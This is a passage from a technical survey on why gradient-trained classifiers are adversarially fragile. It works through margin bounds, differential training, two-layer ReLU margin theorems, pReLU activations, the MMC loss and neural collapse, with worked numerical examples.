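4. The shortest vector with this property is the SVM solution, and its length is 1/γ. Hence ‖u‖ is at least 1/γ.
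5. By Pythagoras, ‖w‖² = ‖u‖² + b²(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …). A boundary with a gap of 2 has a margin of at most 1/‖w‖, which gives the bound.

The components bΔₖ add the same amount to every score, so they don't help separate the classes, and the bias could supply that amount alone. Gradient descent uses them because splitting the amount between b and w keeps ‖w‖² + b² small.

### Two offset points

Let the positive class be the single point (c + 1, D) and the negative class the single point (c − 1, D). The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, which has a margin of 1. For cross-entropy, the first weight has to be 1 to produce a gap of 2. The midpoint must have a score of zero, so the second weight w₂ and the bias must satisfy

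w₂D + b = −c

The pair with the smallest w₂² + b² is w₂ = −cD/(1 + D²) and b = −c/(1 + D²). The margin is therefore

1 / √( 1 + c²D²/(1 + D²)² )

which is exactly the value of Nar and colleagues' bound. The table gives the results for c = 10.

| Offset D | Second weight w₂ | Bias b | Margin (best possible: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.99 | −9.90 | 0.71 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 | 0.20 |
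| 10 | −0.99 | −0.10 | 0.71 |
| 100 | −0.10 | −0.001 | 0.995 |

With D = 1, cross-entropy loses four-fifths of the margin. The smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label of the point (11, 1) lowers its first coordinate by 0.04 and raises its second by 0.19. Most of the perturbation is therefore in the second coordinate, which is the same for both classes and so carries no information about the label.

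The margin recovers as D grows further. A large shared coordinate needs only a small weight to shift every score by −10, so w hardly tilts. If the shared coordinate is small, the same shift would require a large weight, so the bias provides nearly all of it instead. The loss of margin is greatest in between, when the shared coordinate is as large as the constant 1 that multiplies the bias.

Nar and colleagues remark that training becomes more likely to give a poor margin as the data occupy fewer dimensions, because the sum of the Δₖ² gets larger. That holds only if b stays about the same, and in the example it shrinks. Suppose the two points differ only in the first coordinate and share a value of 0.1 in each of K others, so that D = 0.1√K. The margin is 0.71 for K = 1, 0.20 for K = 100, and 0.71 again for K = 10,000, so the number of unused dimensions does not by itself determine how much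 margin is lost.

Moving the origin to the midpoint between the two points makes c and D zero and restores the full margin. Cross-entropy achieves the best possible margin whenever the origin lies on the best boundary, because the SVM solution then has no bias to penalise. Data is usually centred by subtracting the training mean. This sets any coordinate that all the points share to zero, but cross-entropy can still lose some margin. For example, with positive points at (1, 2) and (5, −4) and a negative point at (−1, 2), the best margin is again 1. Subtracting the mean leaves the two points nearest the boundary with a shared offset of 2, and cross-entropy gives a margin of 0.83.

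The margin also depends on the units. Dividing all coordinates by ten turns the case c = 10, D = 1 into points at (1.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1), whose best margin is 0.1. Cross-entropy then reaches 0.0995, which is 99.5% of the best margin, compared with 20% before scaling. The constant that multiplies the bias is now large compared with the shared coordinate, so the bias can provide the offset with a much smaller weight than that coordinate would need.

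Centring the data does not help if the weights are parameterised unfavourably. In *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) studied linear classifiers without a bias in which some weights are single parameters and others are products of several. Their data form two balls of radius r, centred at opposite points μ and −μ at distance 1 from the origin. With ordinary weights, gradient descent reaches the best margin, 1 − r. With mixed weights, it minimises only the size of the single-parameter weights, because a product can grow a lot while its factors grow only a little. If the product-weighted part of μ has length 0.5 and r is 0.51, the margin is 0.15 instead of 0.49, even though the data are centred.

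### Is cross-entropy to blame?

Nar and colleagues write that the problem is not specific to cross-entropy. They argue that when features lie in a low-dimensional subspace, a loss on individual examples leaves some directions of the weights unpenalised, and gradient descent can drift along them. For example, on the two points, gradient descent on the squared difference between the score and the label, starting from zero weights, finds the shortest solution in the extended space that gives scores of exactly 1 and −1. This is the solution in the table, with the same margin of 0.20 when D = 1.

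The problem therefore comes from penalising the bias together with the weights. It can occur with any loss that depends only on w·x + b when gradient descent trains both w and b. Nar and colleagues expect adversarial training to have the same weakness, because the boundary may stay just outside the perturbations used in training even when it could be much further from the data.

### From points to network features

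In a neural network, the bound applies to the last layer and so concerns the feature margin. Nar and colleagues argue that the features tend to have low rank, meaning they span few dimensions. They prove an extreme case of this, in which training keeps all the features on a single line if the penultimate layer is linear and its weight matrix starts at zero.

They also trained a four-layer convolutional network with 84 features on two CIFAR-10 classes. Gradient descent with momentum produced features in a two-dimensional subspace. With Adam or batch normalisation, 20 of the 84 dimensions captured nearly all the variation.

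But low rank alone does not reduce the margin. The line in the proof passes through the origin, so every shared coordinate perpendicular to it is zero and the bound allows the full margin. Any reduction depends on the offset and the bias, which one can't infer from the rank. An offset is plausible in networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so their features have positive averages. But Kunin and colleagues show that the optimal features of a sufficiently expressive network with a normalised last hidden layer have low rank and are centred on the origin.

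Real features also lie near a subspace more often than exactly on one. Nar and colleagues extend the bound to this case in a corollary, which requires only that each Δₖ separate the coordinates of the two classes along rₖ. The corollary drops the term 1/γ² and bounds the margin by 1/√(b²(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …)). It is false as stated, as the points 11 and 9 on a single axis show, with r₁ along the axis and Δ₁ = 10. Cross-entropy gives w = 1 and b = −10, so the bound is 0.01, but the actual margin is 1. The proof squares the inequality w·rₖ ≥ bΔₖ, which is valid only if bΔₖ is not negative. Adding that condition repairs the corollary but excludes this simple case of offset data.

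### Differential training

Since the trouble comes from the bias, Nar and colleagues removed it from the loss. Their method, differential training, applies the logistic loss to differences between points of opposite classes:

loss = sum over all pairs of log( 1 + exp(−w·(p − q)) )

Any offset that the two points share cancels in p − q, and so does b. Applying the theorem of Soudry and colleagues to the differences shows that w converges to the SVM direction. For the two offset points the only difference is (2, 0), so the second weight stays at zero if it starts there. One then sets the bias after training, by putting the boundary halfway between the lowest w·p and the highest w·q:

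b = −(min w·p + max w·q) / 2

With w = (1, 0), this gives b = −(11 + 9)/2 = −10 and the full margin of 1. *Bias of Homotopic Gradient Descent for the Hinge Loss* (2019) proposes the same midpoint rule for the hinge loss and shows that the error in b is at most the error in w times the length of the longest input.

The number of pairs can be very large. Two CIFAR-10 classes with 5,000 training images each form 25 million pairs, but Nar and colleagues needed only a few percent of the pairs to match the test accuracy of cross-entropy. They also prove that one step of stochastic gradient descent separates the training data if the distance between the classes is at least five times the larger class's diameter. Few real datasets are likely to be so well separated.

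The theorem does not carry over to networks that learn their own features. When Nar and colleagues replaced p and q with the features of the two images, the logistic loss failed to give a large input margin. One reason they offer is that the loss doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant of the features. They switched to a squared loss,

loss = sum over all pairs of ( w·φ(p) − w·φ(q) − 1 )²

where φ(p) stands for the features of image p. Their partial explanation for its better results is that gradient descent on a squared error is more likely to end at a solution with a small Lipschitz constant.

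### Planes against horses

Nar and colleagues tested the squared version on the plane and horse images in CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network. Both training methods reached zero training error. Standard test accuracy was 93.65% with cross-entropy and 94.65% with differential training.

The networks differed far more under attack. PGD fooled the cross-entropy network with small perturbations, but needed large ones to fool the differentially trained network on most images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change, gave a similar result on test images. Under PGD, the differentially trained network was almost as accurate on test images as on training images. Nar and colleagues contrast this with the large robust generalisation gap that Schmidt and colleagues found, and suggest that differential training achieves robustness with less data.

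If this result is correct, it would be strong evidence against the scarce-data explanation, since the network was trained on only 10,000 images, none of them adversarial. But planes and horses are much easier to tell apart than ten classes, and the test predates AutoAttack. Nar and colleagues used standard attacks from a software library and no adaptive attack.

The experiment also changed two things at once, pairing the images and replacing the logistic loss with a squared one. Some algebra suggests that the pairing mattered little. Averaged over all pairs, the squared loss equals

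V₊ + V₋ + (m₊ − m₋ − 1)²

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean scores of the two classes, and V₊ and V₋ are the variances of the scores within each class. Now take an ordinary squared loss on single images, with targets of ½ and −½, equal weight for each class and the best possible bias. It equals the same expression, except that the last term is half as large. Differential training of a network is thus very close to ordinary training with a squared loss and a well-chosen bias.

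### A later test of the squared loss

There seems to be no published re-test of differential training. The closest evidence comes from *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021). They trained networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes without adversarial examples, using either cross-entropy or a squared loss whose targets are ten equally spaced points on a sphere. Standard accuracy was about 94% to 95% in every case. The table gives accuracy under attack at an l-infinity budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

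| Network | Loss | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Squared | 30.5% | 4.1% |
| WRN-16-10 | Cross-entropy | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| WRN-16-10 | Squared | 37.5% | 5.4% |

Under PGD, the squared loss appears to add 22 points of accuracy for the first network and 36 for the second, but under AutoAttack the gains shrink to 1.4 and 5.0 points. At the usual budget of 8/255, the WRN-16-10 trained with the squared loss has 7.9% accuracy under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack.

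Hu and colleagues note that maximizing the squared loss is a poor way to attack a network, because scaling up all the outputs can increase the loss without changing the predicted class. They therefore ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and also tried attacking the angle between the output and its target, which rarely did better. So the weakness that AutoAttack exposed was easy to miss even with a partly adapted attack. Much of the robustness that Nar and colleagues measured may also be due to a weak attack, but only a stronger attack on their networks could settle that.

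Hu and colleagues did find a gain that held up under AutoAttack when they used the squared loss within adversarial training, but it was only about three points.

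## Two-layer networks: why a large margin in the weights can be a small one in the input

For a linear classifier without a bias, cross-entropy training converges to the boundary with the largest l-2 margin. A similar theorem holds for many neural networks, but its margin is relative to the size of the weights. In some two-layer networks, increasing that margin reduces the margin in the input.

### The margin that gradient flow increases

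Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. ReLU networks without biases have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. A two-layer network may also have biases in its hidden layer:

f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₖ ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ)

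The sign of f(x) gives the label. Multiplying every w, b and v by c multiplies f by c², so L is 2. With θ for the list of all weights and biases, the normalised margin is

(smallest value of y f(x) on the training set) / ‖θ‖^L

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li prove that once the training loss is low enough for every example to be classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. As the weights grow, the smoothed and exact versions become equal. The direction of θ tends towards stationary points of this problem:

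minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example

The result covers the exponential loss, the logistic loss and softmax cross-entropy, where the true class's logit minus the largest other logit replaces y f(x). A stationary point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are the first-order conditions for a minimum. For a linear classifier, any such point is a global optimum, but for a network it may not even be a local one.

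### Why this is not the input margin

The input margin depends on the output at the image and on how fast the output falls as the image changes. The constraint requires the output to be at least 1. In a linear classifier, the slope of the output is the weight vector, so the shortest weight vector that meets the constraint gives the largest input margin.

In a ReLU network, the slope of the output at an image depends on which neurons are active there. A neuron that is inactive near the image adds to ‖θ‖² but not to the slope, so the network can have large weights while its output changes slowly around each training image. Conversely, a few short weight vectors that each help classify many images can make the output steep around all of them.

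Lyu and Li note that the normalised margin divided by a Lipschitz constant is a lower bound on the input margin, so a large normalised margin rules out very small input margins. But the bound can be extremely loose, so a network with a tiny normalised margin may be far more robust than one with a large normalised margin.

Lyu and Li expected longer training to improve robustness. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST, raising the learning rate as the loss fell, until the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. The normalised margin after 10,000 epochs was about 0.0012, compared with 0.00018 at a constant learning rate, and l-2 robustness improved noticeably on training and test images. The margins in the weights and in the input can therefore grow together on real data.

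### Nearly orthogonal data

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, found data on which the two margins conflict. They assume the following:

- The network has two layers and ReLU units, and gradient flow trains both layers on the logistic or exponential loss until it classifies every example correctly.
- There are n training examples with d coordinates, each of length √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size.
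- The examples are nearly orthogonal. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, n is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).
- Each class makes up at least a fixed share c of the examples.

A robust network for such data has one neuron for each example, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off near all the other examples. If no inner product between two different examples exceeds d/2 in absolute value, changing the network's label for any training example takes an l-2 perturbation longer than √d/8. Since two examples are never more than 2√d apart, no classifier could do better by more than a constant factor.

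Gradient flow reaches a different network. Vardi and colleagues prove that, at every stationary point of the margin problem, perturbations of length at most a constant times √(d/n)/c change the network's label on every training example. The same vector works for all the examples, with its sign reversed for the negative class. It points along the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, so it does not depend on which stationary point training approaches. The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights.

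When n is proportional to d and the inner products are bounded, the attack has bounded length, while the robust network withstands perturbations of order √d. Random points on the sphere have larger inner products, and the theorem covers only about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. The attack length then grows roughly as d^(1/4), which is still much less than √d.

### Three networks for the same 3,332 examples

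Suppose there are n = 3,332 examples in d = 10,000 dimensions, half in each class, all exactly orthogonal to each other and of length 100. We can compare three networks that output exactly 1 or −1 on every example.

The first network has one neuron per example, with weights 2x/d for example x, bias −1 and output weight y. The neuron for x receives an input of 1 at x and −1 at every other example, so a perturbation shorter than 50 can't switch off the right neuron or switch on a wrong one. The second network has weights x/d and no biases. Each example is on the threshold of every other example's neuron, so an arbitrarily small perturbation can switch on all 1,666 neurons of the wrong class.

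The third has only two neurons, one for each class. The weights of the positive neuron are proportional to the sum of the positive examples minus 0.14 times the sum of the negative ones, and its bias puts the negative examples exactly on its threshold. The negative neuron is its mirror image. This network satisfies the KKT conditions. The table gives the smallest ‖θ‖² that can be reached by rescaling each neuron's input and output weights without changing the network's outputs.

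| Network | ‖θ‖² | Normalised margin | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, bias −1 | 6,665 | 0.00015 | at least 50 |
| One neuron per example, no bias | 67 | 0.015 | 2.4 |
| Two neurons | 1.5 | 0.65 | 1.7 |

The two-neuron network has over 4,000 times the normalised margin of the first network but less than a twentieth of its input margin. An attacker can defeat it by moving the input by only 0.03 along the direction of each training example. Each of these changes lowers the correct output by 0.0003, and together 3,332 of them lower it from 1 to 0.

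Gradient flow does not necessarily reach this particular network. But with the constants in Vardi and colleagues' proof, a perturbation of length 8.7 is enough to change the output from 1 to −1 or lower in any network that gradient flow can reach.

### How the proof works

At a stationary point, the weights of every neuron are a combination of training examples. Example i enters the weights of neuron j with the coefficient λᵢyᵢvⱼ if the neuron is active on it. Here λᵢ is a non-negative number that measures how strongly the constraint for example i binds, and it is zero if y f(x) is above 1. Vardi and colleagues use this to follow the output as they subtract a multiple of u, the sum of all the examples times their labels, from a positive example:

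1. Every training example has y f(x) equal to exactly 1. If some example had more, its λ would be zero, and the other examples would need large coefficients to produce its output. Near-orthogonality would then push one of those others above 1 too, although its λ is positive, which is a contradiction.
2. The inputs to the neurons with positive output weights do not rise, because each such neuron's weights have a positive inner product with u.
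3. The inputs to the neurons with negative output weights rise. Some of these neurons may start below their threshold, but only by a limited amount, and a short first move brings them all up to it.
4. From there, every further step lowers the output. The negative neurons have to be sensitive enough to produce −1 on the negative examples, which gives a lower limit on how fast the output falls. A second move, also short, lowers it by 2.

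The proof requires small datasets, but the effect also appears in larger ones. Vardi and colleagues ran experiments with input dimension d from 100 to 1,000 and up to d^1.5 random examples. They found a single short perturbation that changed the predicted label of every example on or near the margin, which included at least 92% of the examples. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than ordinary training reaches.

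### Clusters and unseen examples

The theorem concerns perturbations of the training examples and does not establish whether the network classifies new examples correctly. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) answered this question in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* for data in k Gaussian clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. k can grow almost in proportion to d if the clusters are tight, or roughly as √d if the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1.

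If gradient flow trains on about k log² d examples, enough to include every cluster, and reaches a low loss, it converges to a network with very low standard error. But when each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) makes that network misclassify nearly all new examples. As before, neither result depends on the width or the starting weights. Yet a two-layer network exists that classifies new examples correctly and withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

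Under the theorem, the network remains vulnerable even when the training set grows faster than any power of d, so scarce data can't explain this failure. Frei and colleagues also consider the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new point the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, changing this rule's answer takes a perturbation of order √d, so the same examples contain enough information for a robust classifier. Under the Gaussian lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, no learning rule can produce a robust classifier from too few examples.

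Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that, on clustered data, gradient descent drives the weights of each hidden neuron towards an average of cluster centres, even though each cluster has its own identifying feature. They also found averaging in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They suggest that more detailed supervision, which would change neither the loss nor the number of images, can make networks more robust.

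### A different activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the logistic loss and gradient flow but replaced the ReLU. They call their activation pReLU. For a neuron with weights w it is

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. A larger p reduces the neuron's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. The network remains homogeneous with L = 2, so the normalised margin still governs its training.

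The data have K clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1. A network with two neurons, each pointing along the average centre of one class, is vulnerable to perturbations just longer than 1/√K. A pReLU network with p of at least 2 and one neuron direction per cluster withstands perturbations of length up to nearly √2/2, or 0.71, if the clusters are tight. With 100 clusters, the first network is vulnerable to perturbations just longer than 0.1, while the limit for the second is still about 0.71.

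The exponent p determines whether a single averaged neuron or separate neurons give the larger normalised margin. For a class with six clusters, a single averaged neuron needs squared weights that sum to 2 × 6^(p/2) to output 1 on every centre, while six separate neurons need 2 × 6 = 12.

| Exponent p | One averaged neuron | Six separate neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 29.4 | 12 |

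The same pressure towards small weights thus favours the fragile network when p = 1 and the robust one when p = 3.

The early steps of training support the same conclusion. When the starting weights are tiny, neurons first change direction and only later grow. Suppose a neuron's direction has cosines 0.8 and 0.6 with two cluster centres of its class. With p = 1, both centres pull equally and the neuron turns towards their average. With p = 3, the pulls are proportional to the squares of the cosines, 0.64 and 0.36, so the neuron turns towards the nearer centre. Min and Vidal prove this tendency for training sets that contain only the cluster centres.

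They conjectured that full training ends at the corresponding networks, and supported this with simulations of ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a later paper, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, which announces a proof for Gaussian clusters of this kind.

Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks with cross-entropy to separate even MNIST digits from odd. Increasing the exponent p raised accuracy under an l-infinity attack and slightly raised standard accuracy. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gain. When p is very large, the output and its gradient nearly vanish for most inputs. Min and Vidal mention this as an obstacle to training, but it could also cause gradient masking.

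### Under adversarial training

These theorems describe training on unaltered examples. In the example with 3,332 points, adversarial training with an l-2 budget above 1.7 could not produce the two-neuron network, because that network misclassifies perturbed training points and its adversarial loss stays high. With a budget below 1.7, the network classifies every perturbed training point correctly, so adversarial training could still produce it.

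Kumano studies a much simpler setting, the linear transformer that classifies points from two Gaussian clouds. The paper proves that if gradient flow trains only the last layer on the adversarial loss, the classifier approaches the lowest possible robust error as the number of training tasks and examples grows. The loss is a convex function of that layer's weights, so every stationary point is a global minimum, which is not guaranteed when both layers of a ReLU network are trained.

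Activations also affect adversarial training of deep networks. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested smooth, ReLU-like activations with an adjustable maximum second derivative. One was x/(1 + exp(−αx)), which approaches the ReLU as α grows and has a maximum second derivative of α/2. They trained a ResNet-18 with three adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a WRN-28-10 with one of these methods on CIFAR-10.

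Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the activation's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, and lower outside that range. The peak was in a similar place for every method and both networks, but each setting had only one training run. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss curving more sharply as the weights change, which they associate with worse robust accuracy on new images. This mechanism is different from averaging, so their result doesn't test Min and Vidal's explanation.

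### Loss, optimiser or architecture?

These theorems, including Lyu and Li's, don't cover the squared loss, because it has no exponential tail and reaches zero at finite weights. But *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that, on exactly orthogonal inputs, gradient flow on the squared loss finds the smallest weights that fit the labels.

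For the 3,332 examples and a network without biases, those weights again amount to one averaged neuron per class, and a perturbation of length 1.7 still makes the network misclassify. Replacing cross-entropy therefore does not improve robustness here. On data that are only nearly orthogonal, the 2026 paper finds that ReLU networks can end at solutions other than the smallest one. The robustness of those solutions is a separate question.

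The optimiser contributes through its bias towards small weights, but an explicit penalty can create the same bias. Lyu and Li cite a proof that penalising the squared size of the weights also leads to the largest normalised margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. An optimiser that kept a different measure of size small might reach a more robust network, but Vardi and colleagues leave that question open.

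In these examples, the architecture has the clearest effect. Changing the activation reverses which network needs smaller weights, while the loss and the optimiser stay the same. Some fragility may exist before training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) analyses convolutional networks with random weights. But random networks are a poor guide to trained ones, and the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues cover only two layers, so neither result shows how much of the fragility of a deep CIFAR-10 network comes from its architecture.

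## The argument that softmax cross-entropy scatters features, and the loss built on it

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, combined the two explanations for fragile classifiers. They accepted Schmidt and colleagues' conclusion that robust learning needs more samples and that CIFAR-10 may have too few. The images are fixed, but training determines where their features lie. They reasoned that if a loss packed the features of each class closely together, every image would have enough neighbours for robust learning. They argued that softmax cross-entropy spreads features out, and proposed the MMC loss to replace it.

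### Sample density and loss contours

Pang and colleagues borrow their definition of sample density from physics:

density near h = (number of training points in a small region around h) / (volume of the region)

Here h is a point in feature space. The region is a thin shell of all points where the loss lies between c and c + Δc. The density is assumed to be about the same throughout a shell, because training moves features only to lower the loss.

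The volume of a shell depends on the loss contours, the surfaces on which the loss is constant. Pang and colleagues derive these for quadratic logits:

zᵢ = −σᵢ‖h − μᵢ‖² + aᵢ

Each class i has a centre μᵢ, a constant aᵢ and a number σᵢ that is larger when the class has a smaller variance. Ordinary linear logits wᵢ·h + bᵢ fit this form with μᵢ = wᵢ/2 and every σᵢ equal to 1, except for a term −‖h‖² that is the same in every logit and so does not affect the softmax.

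Let y be the true class and r the wrong class with the largest logit. If the other wrong classes contribute little, the loss equals c where

z_y − z_r = −log(e^c − 1)

When σ_y and σ_r are equal, the squared terms cancel and the contour is a flat hyperplane. When they differ, it is a sphere with centre M and radius R:

M = (σ_y μ_y − σ_r μ_r) / (σ_y − σ_r)

R² = B + log(e^c − 1) / (σ_y − σ_r)

where B does not depend on c. For unequal variances, Pang and colleagues' first theorem states that

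density ∝ N_yr × p(c) / R^(d−1)

where d is the number of features, N_yr is the number of training points of class y whose strongest rival is r, and p(c) is the probability density of their loss values.

If the true class has the larger variance, R grows without limit as the loss approaches zero, so the points move further from M and the density falls towards zero. If it has the smaller variance, the loss cannot reach zero.

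An example with one feature shows both effects. Suppose class A has its centre at 1 with σ = 1, class B has its centre at −1 with σ = 2, and both constants aᵢ are zero. A point of class A at its own centre has a loss of 0.00034. Moving it out to 1.67 lowers the loss to one millionth, and moving it to 2.97 lowers it to 10⁻¹². For class B, the lowest possible loss, 0.00034, occurs at −3 instead of at the centre.

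The drift is slow because R² grows only in proportion to |log c|. Pang and colleagues add that batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, keeps the features from moving to infinity.

### What the theorem leaves out

Ordinary softmax cross-entropy has equal variances, so the theorem does not apply to it. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark, where they claim only that cross-entropy gives no explicit supervision of the density. In their abstract, they go further and say that cross-entropy encourages features to spread out sparsely. The theorem does apply to Wan and colleagues' 2018 large-margin Gaussian mixture loss, which trains a separate variance for each class.

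The weaker claim is correct. With ten classes, the differences between the class weights span at most nine dimensions. In a network with 64 features, a point can therefore move in at least 55 directions without changing its cross-entropy. Within the other nine, the loss keeps falling as the features move further out. Nothing in the formula pulls the points of a class together, or pushes them apart in those 55 directions.

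Pang and colleagues also object that the density is proportional to N_yr, which averages about N/K² for N training points and K classes. On CIFAR-10 that is 500 points, compared with 5,000 in a whole class. But at least some of this tenfold difference arises because the theorem divides by the volume of the entire shell, while the points with strongest rival r occupy only part of the sphere.

The paper cites earlier plots of networks with only two features, in which the classes spread out. These plots are a poor guide to ordinary networks, because ten clusters that are all the same distance from each other need nine dimensions.

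### The MMC loss and its centres

The MMC loss has no softmax. For an image of class y with features h it is

MMC loss = ½‖h − μ_y‖²

where the centres μ₁, …, μ_K stay fixed throughout training. At test time, the network picks the class with the nearest centre. All the centres have the same length, which Pang and colleagues set to 10, and they are as far apart as possible. For two classes they are the ends of a line segment, for three the corners of an equilateral triangle, and for four the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

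A short algorithm constructs the centres. It puts the first on the first coordinate axis. For each later centre, it chooses the coordinates one by one so that the cosine with every earlier centre is −1/(K − 1), and then uses one new coordinate to bring the length to 1. It then multiplies every centre by 10. With three classes, this gives (10, 0), (−5, 8.66) and (−5, −8.66). The algorithm works whenever the number of classes is at most d + 1.

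For ten classes, the inner product of any two centres is −100/9, or −11.1. The squared distance between them is 100 + 100 + 22.2 = 222.2, so they are 14.9 apart. Features within half that distance, 7.45, of the correct centre are nearer to it than to any other, so the network correctly classifies every image with an MMC loss below 27.8.

The centres come from an earlier paper, *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2018), which builds on a 1975 result by Bradley Efron. Efron showed that for two Gaussian classes, logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy, needs more training data than linear discriminant analysis to reach the same error. Pang, Du and Zhu looked for the class means that would make linear discriminant analysis most robust if its inputs were Gaussian with unit variance. In that case, the average distance from a point to the boundary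 between two classes is close to half the distance between the class means, so the best arrangement maximises the smallest distance between any two means.

If no mean can be longer than √A, spacing the means evenly makes the smallest distance between them as large as possible. The squared distances over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs add up to at most K²A, so their average is at most 2KA/(K − 1). The smallest squared distance can't exceed the average, so it is also at most 2KA/(K − 1), and the evenly spaced means attain this value for every pair. With K = 10 and A = 100, it is 222.2.

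The 2018 method kept the softmax, used the fixed centres as the weights of the last layer, and trained the rest of the network with cross-entropy. The table compares that loss with the MMC loss for ten classes, with features on the line from the origin through the correct centre.

| Position of the features | Cross-entropy with fixed centres | MMC loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × centre | 0.00013 | 40.5 |
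| 0.5 × centre | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ | 12.5 |
| centre | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 |
| 2 × centre | 3 × 10⁻⁹⁶ | 50 |

Once features are a tenth of the way from the origin to their class centre, cross-entropy and its gradient are almost zero, so the loss hardly moves them any further. The MMC loss keeps pulling them towards the centre, whether they fall short of it or overshoot it.

Wen and colleagues had used the same squared distance in their 2016 center loss, but with centres that the network learns. On its own, the center loss shrinks all features and centres to zero, so one has to balance it with a cross-entropy term. Fixing the centres avoids this.

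### Density under the MMC loss

The contours of the MMC loss are spheres around the centre with radius √(2c). Pang and colleagues' second theorem gives the density for a class with N_y training points as

density ∝ N_y × p(c) / c^((d−1)/2)

They conclude that the density rises steeply as the loss falls to zero. Their exponent is slightly wrong and should be (d − 2)/2, because the proof multiplies the surface area of the sphere by Δc, but the shell's thickness is Δc/√(2c).

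The factor p(c) matters more, because it also depends on c. If the features of a class form a round Gaussian cluster with variance s² in each direction, p(c) is proportional to c^((d−2)/2) × exp(−c/s²). The power of c cancels the corrected denominator exactly, leaving a density proportional to exp(−c/s²), which is finite even at the centre. A low loss on one image therefore doesn't imply an extreme density around it. The density rises when training shrinks the whole cluster, which the MMC loss encourages. Halving every distance from the centre multiplies the density by 2^d.

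Density also depends on the scale of the features. If we double all the features of a network and halve the weights of its last layer, every prediction stays the same, but the density falls by a factor of 2^d, where d is the number of features. With 64 features, that factor is about 2 × 10¹⁹. A fair comparison between losses has to measure the spread within classes relative to the distance between classes.

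### Why dense features need not be robust

The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues does not support the idea that robustness comes from close neighbours. In the example with 10,000 coordinates and noise of 4, two points of the same class are typically 566 apart, while an attacker with a budget of 0.5 per coordinate can move a point by at most 50. Yet 16 samples are enough to train a robust classifier, because averaging them reduces the noise in its weights.

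The lower bound in that model also applies to networks trained with the MMC loss. If the sample is too small, rearranging its features cannot supply the missing information about the class means.

A large feature margin protects an image only if the features change slowly with the input. An image whose features lie exactly on an MMC centre is safe against l-2 changes smaller than 7.45/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the feature map. The MMC loss places no limit on L, but guaranteeing safety at the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, which allows l-2 changes of up to 1.74, would require L to be at most 4.3.

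A network can reach an MMC loss of zero on the training images with any decision boundary that classifies them correctly. Suppose we add layers to such a network that send each input to the centre of its predicted class, with a very steep transition at the boundary. Every training image outside the transition then has an MMC loss of zero, and the features of each class are packed into a single point. But the boundary has not moved, so a cat image that was 0.025 from being classified as a dog is still that close.

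Evenly spaced centres may also suit some classes poorly. Cats look more like dogs than like ships, but the MMC centres for cat and dog are as far apart as those for cat and ship. The features may then have to change faster between cats and dogs than between cats and ships, which works against robustness where the classes are most alike. For datasets with related classes, Pang and colleagues suggested placing the centres of similar classes close together, but they left the experiments to future work.

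### Neural collapse

A year later, researchers found that ordinary cross-entropy training can produce almost the arrangement that the MMC loss prescribes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks long after they had stopped making errors on the training set. They used three architectures and seven datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and trained for 300 to 350 epochs with cross-entropy and a small penalty on the weights. They observed four trends, which they call neural collapse:

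- The features of each class gather around their mean, so that the spread within classes becomes negligible compared with the distance between them.
- Measured from their common average, the class means become equally long and evenly spaced, with cosines of −1/(K − 1).
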